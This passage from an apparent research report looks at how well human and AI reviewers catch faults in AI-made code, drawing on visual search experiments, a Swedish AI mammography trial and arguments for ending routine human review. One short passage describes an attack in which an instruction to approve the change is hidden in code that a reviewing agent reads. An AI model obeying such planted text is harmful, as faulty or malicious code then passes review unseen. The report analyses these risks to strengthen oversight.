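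Chen and Howe simulated breast screening to test whether planted targets are a better use of time than a second reader. Either two people searched every image, or one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images with a planted target. The planted targets raised the hit rate in both experiments. With blurred spots that resembled tumours, though, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, although each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, all without medical training.

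An easier change is to ask reviewers a different question. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes experiments in which people had to pick the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not it contained one. This sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect. Asking code reviewers which line they are least sure about would be similar, but somebody would still have to decide whether that line is faulty. Becker and colleagues cite a follow-up in which people first picked the most similar item and then judged whether it was a target, and the low-prevalence effect returned at the second step.

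They also cite experiments that used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at. This didn't make the searches more thorough or reduce the effect. It suggests that highlighting unread lines in a review tool may not help, though people reading code may use such a display differently.

### Seeded faults at airports and in code

Airports already plant targets during real baggage screening. Threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags, and tells the screener at once if they have caught it. Many countries require the system. It is used mainly to train screeners and measure their performance, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must take remedial training. It is less certain whether the system also helps screeners catch real weapons. In the experiment with letters, planted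 targets made up a sixth of all displays, a much larger share than airports use.

Many of the code review experiments in this report used seeded faults, but only to measure detection. No published study seems to have tested whether regularly planting faults makes reviewers better at catching real ones.

The amount of extra reviewing would depend on how common faults have to seem. If 1 change in 100 is faulty, a team has to add 10 faulty changes per 100 to raise the prevalence to 10%, and 98 to raise it to 50%. Ten extra reviews per hundred is a substantial amount of work, but it lets the team measure the share of faults its reviewers catch (the hit rate), which an approval rate can't show. If reviewers catch 70% of the seeded faults after 1,000 real changes and 100 seeded ones, the team would know the hit rate to within about nine percentage points either way.

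The measured rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A team that plants swapped arguments because they are easy to generate learns little about mistakes in the refund policy. The team also has to keep planted faults from reaching users, since a reviewer's approval would normally release them.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are a remedy for the vigilance decrement. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for research on security screening, reports that breaks generally help people in attention tasks. It also describes a study of working airport screeners whose hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. The hit rate dropped by only 2% at first, then fell more steeply.

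The evidence for very short breaks is weaker. In 2011 Ariga and Lleras reported that people who switched briefly to another task twice during a long session showed no vigilance decrement. Helton and Russell tested the idea in 2012 and did not find this protection (*Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*).

Breaks can't help reviewers of AI-made changes much if time on task causes few of their misses, as in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. Rotation, in which reviewers take turns or swap tasks, has the same limit, and it may bring in someone who knows the code less well. It still makes sense for a reviewer who feels tired to stop, but a rota probably won't raise a team's hit rate by much.

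### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can catch a fault that the first missed, whatever the reason for the miss. If each misses 40% of faults and their misses are independent, 16% of faults (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, and together they catch 84%.

Two reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, together they flag 9.75%. A single reviewer with the same sensitivity who accepted that many false alarms would catch about 73% of the faults, up from 60%. So one reviewer who flags more readily would achieve about half of the gain from adding a second reviewer.

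The figure of 16% is also too optimistic, because some faults are hard for everybody. Suppose that each reviewer misses 10% of the easy half of the faults and 70% of the hard half. That is still 40% overall, but two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all faults. For equally good reviewers who work separately, the general formula is

share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across faults

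which here gives 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If everyone overlooked the same 40% of faults and caught all the others, the second reviewer would add nothing.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks, three of 12 people missed the fault in the billing program, and 11 of 12 missed the one in the timetable. Squaring the average miss rate of 58% gives an estimate that two people would both miss 34% of such faults. Squaring each rate separately gives 6% and 84%, which average 45%.

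Experiments with real pairs disagree about how much a second searcher helps. Chen and Howe report that in Wolfe's 2007 study, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. One reason may be what *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) calls deterministic errors, in which something about the target or scene makes the target hard to find, so a second look would probably fail too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers.

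For code, Hatton found that individuals caught an average of 53% of the faults and teams of two caught 76%. If teammates missed faults independently, a team would catch 78%, so shared blind spots seem to have reduced detection very little, unless discussion made up for the loss. However, in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team on a live commercial project and found that team size made no significant difference to how well the teams detected defects.

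Giving the two reviewers different jobs should reduce the overlap. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for one type than when one person searched for all types. One reviewer could check a change for security while the other compares it with the specification.

### AI checkers beside a human reviewer

The second reviewer can also be an AI system. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes a language model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to write critiques of code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

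AI reviewers have since become common. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. AI agents had started 56% of them. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. The agents' suggestions that developers adopted made the code longer and more complex.

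A low adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean a low hit rate. Developers may ignore a correct suggestion because it is trivial, and an agent that comments on everything could still catch more faults than a person who comments twice. But people who ignore five suggestions in six may well start to skim them, and could then miss the one about the missing equals sign. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment.

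Agent reviewers can also share the author's blind spots. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent was reviewing its own work, so it could easily repeat any misunderstanding of the task.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest randomised evidence on people working with an AI checker comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, an AI system scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores.

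Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and the false alarm rate was unchanged. The improvement therefore reflects a gain in sensitivity (d′) of about 0.22, not just a greater willingness to flag scans. Interim results reported by ecancer had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading.

The hit rates slightly overstate the share of cancers found, because a missed cancer counts only if it comes to light before the next screening. Such cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be chance. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 cancers in the group without AI (74 found at screening and 26 later), the AI group had about 95 found at screening and 23 later. The radiologists with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about three fewer came to light between screenings.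 Some of the other 18 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm.

The trial still shows that a checker can save experts a great deal of reading without lowering detection, at least when it directs them to the riskiest cases. The same could well be true for code. But the trial doesn't support removing the human reader, because a radiologist looked at every woman's images. The AI system mostly replaced the second reader.

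Unlike a tumour, code may also come from an AI system whose misunderstandings the checker shares. Radiologists are looking for one disease, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cases they missed, which gives developers good data for training and testing the checker. Code can have many kinds of faults, some of which depend on rules that the code doesn't contain, and few companies count the faults that get past review.

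### The case for ending routine human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that agents should take over the review of most changes, including incremental features, bug fixes and tidying. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The argument has three premises, which are best answered separately.

One premise is that agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost. Monperrus cites agents that resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real problems reported by GitHub users. But fixing a reported problem doesn't show that an agent can notice an unreported one. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI comments were about as good as those of trained reviewers, but lists a controlled comparison on known defects as research still to be done. Monperrus concedes that claims for either side rest on "proxy evidence"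 without that comparison. Anthropic's classifier did far better than people on clearly dangerous commands, so the premise may already hold for some kinds of fault.

Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives only an illusion of assurance and can't keep up with the volume. The experiments on plausible faults partly support the first claim. People missed most of the silent defects in the Python tasks, but catching the rest is real protection if nothing else would have caught them. The claim about volume is stronger, since reviewers' load roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. The increased load is a reason to choose what people read, but it doesn't show how much they should read.

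The last premise is that the drawbacks of routine human review now outweigh its benefits. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and as agents catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find. Monperrus does not estimate the break-even point, but a rough calculation is easy. Suppose that 1% of changes are faulty and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults, so that 0.2% of changes still have one. If a person takes ten minutes per change and catches half of the remaining faults, reading saves time only when a missed fault causes more than 10,000 minutes of work (10 / (0.002 × 0.5)), or about a month of working time. A leak of customers' passwords could easily cause that much work, but a misplaced button would not.

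One objection is that an agent may approve a fault it can't see. Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree, preferably agents built on different models. As with human pairs, this helps only as far as their misses are independent, and Monperrus lists shared blind spots among agents as an open question. In response to objections about ethics and architecture, Monperrus makes the fair point that line-by-line review was never the right place to settle such matters.

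Deliberate attacks are harder to address. Someone could hide an instruction to approve the change in a comment or other text that the reviewing agent reads in the code. Monperrus accepts that no defence fully solves this. Human reviewers miss many problems, but they wouldn't obey an instruction hidden in the code.

The proposed role for people also has a gap. They would read a structured summary of what the agents agreed on and step in when the agents are unsure. But the summary can't show a fault that all the agents overlooked, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may not be unsure.

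### Saving people for plans and high-risk changes

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that overseers often approve without paying attention, but they want to help the overseer instead of removing the job. They call on developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They also call on employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use.

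The concern about skills is also a problem for Monperrus's plan. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators have when they need to step in. Developers who no longer read ordinary changes may be worse at reading the dangerous ones. But nobody seems to have tested whether the measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend help people catch more of an agent's faults, and each added pause is another prompt that people may click through without checking.

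Both proposals are compatible with giving people fewer but more important decisions. Plans are an obvious thing to ask people to review, since Claude Code users seem to engage with them more than with permission prompts.

Choosing which changes people review can raise or lower the prevalence of faults among them. Suppose that 1% of changes are faulty and an AI checker marks 10% of changes as risky, including 80% of the faulty ones. A reviewer who reads only the marked changes would encounter a fault in 8% of them. A reviewer who reads only the changes that the checker passed would encounter a fault in about one in 450, which is another example of Sawyer and Hancock's prevalence paradox.

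People can learn what the checker misses only by reading changes it did not mark, and they could read a random sample of these. If they find no faults in 300 changes and would have noticed any, the true share of unmarked changes with faults is probably below 1%. If they notice only half of all faults, that share is probably below 2%.
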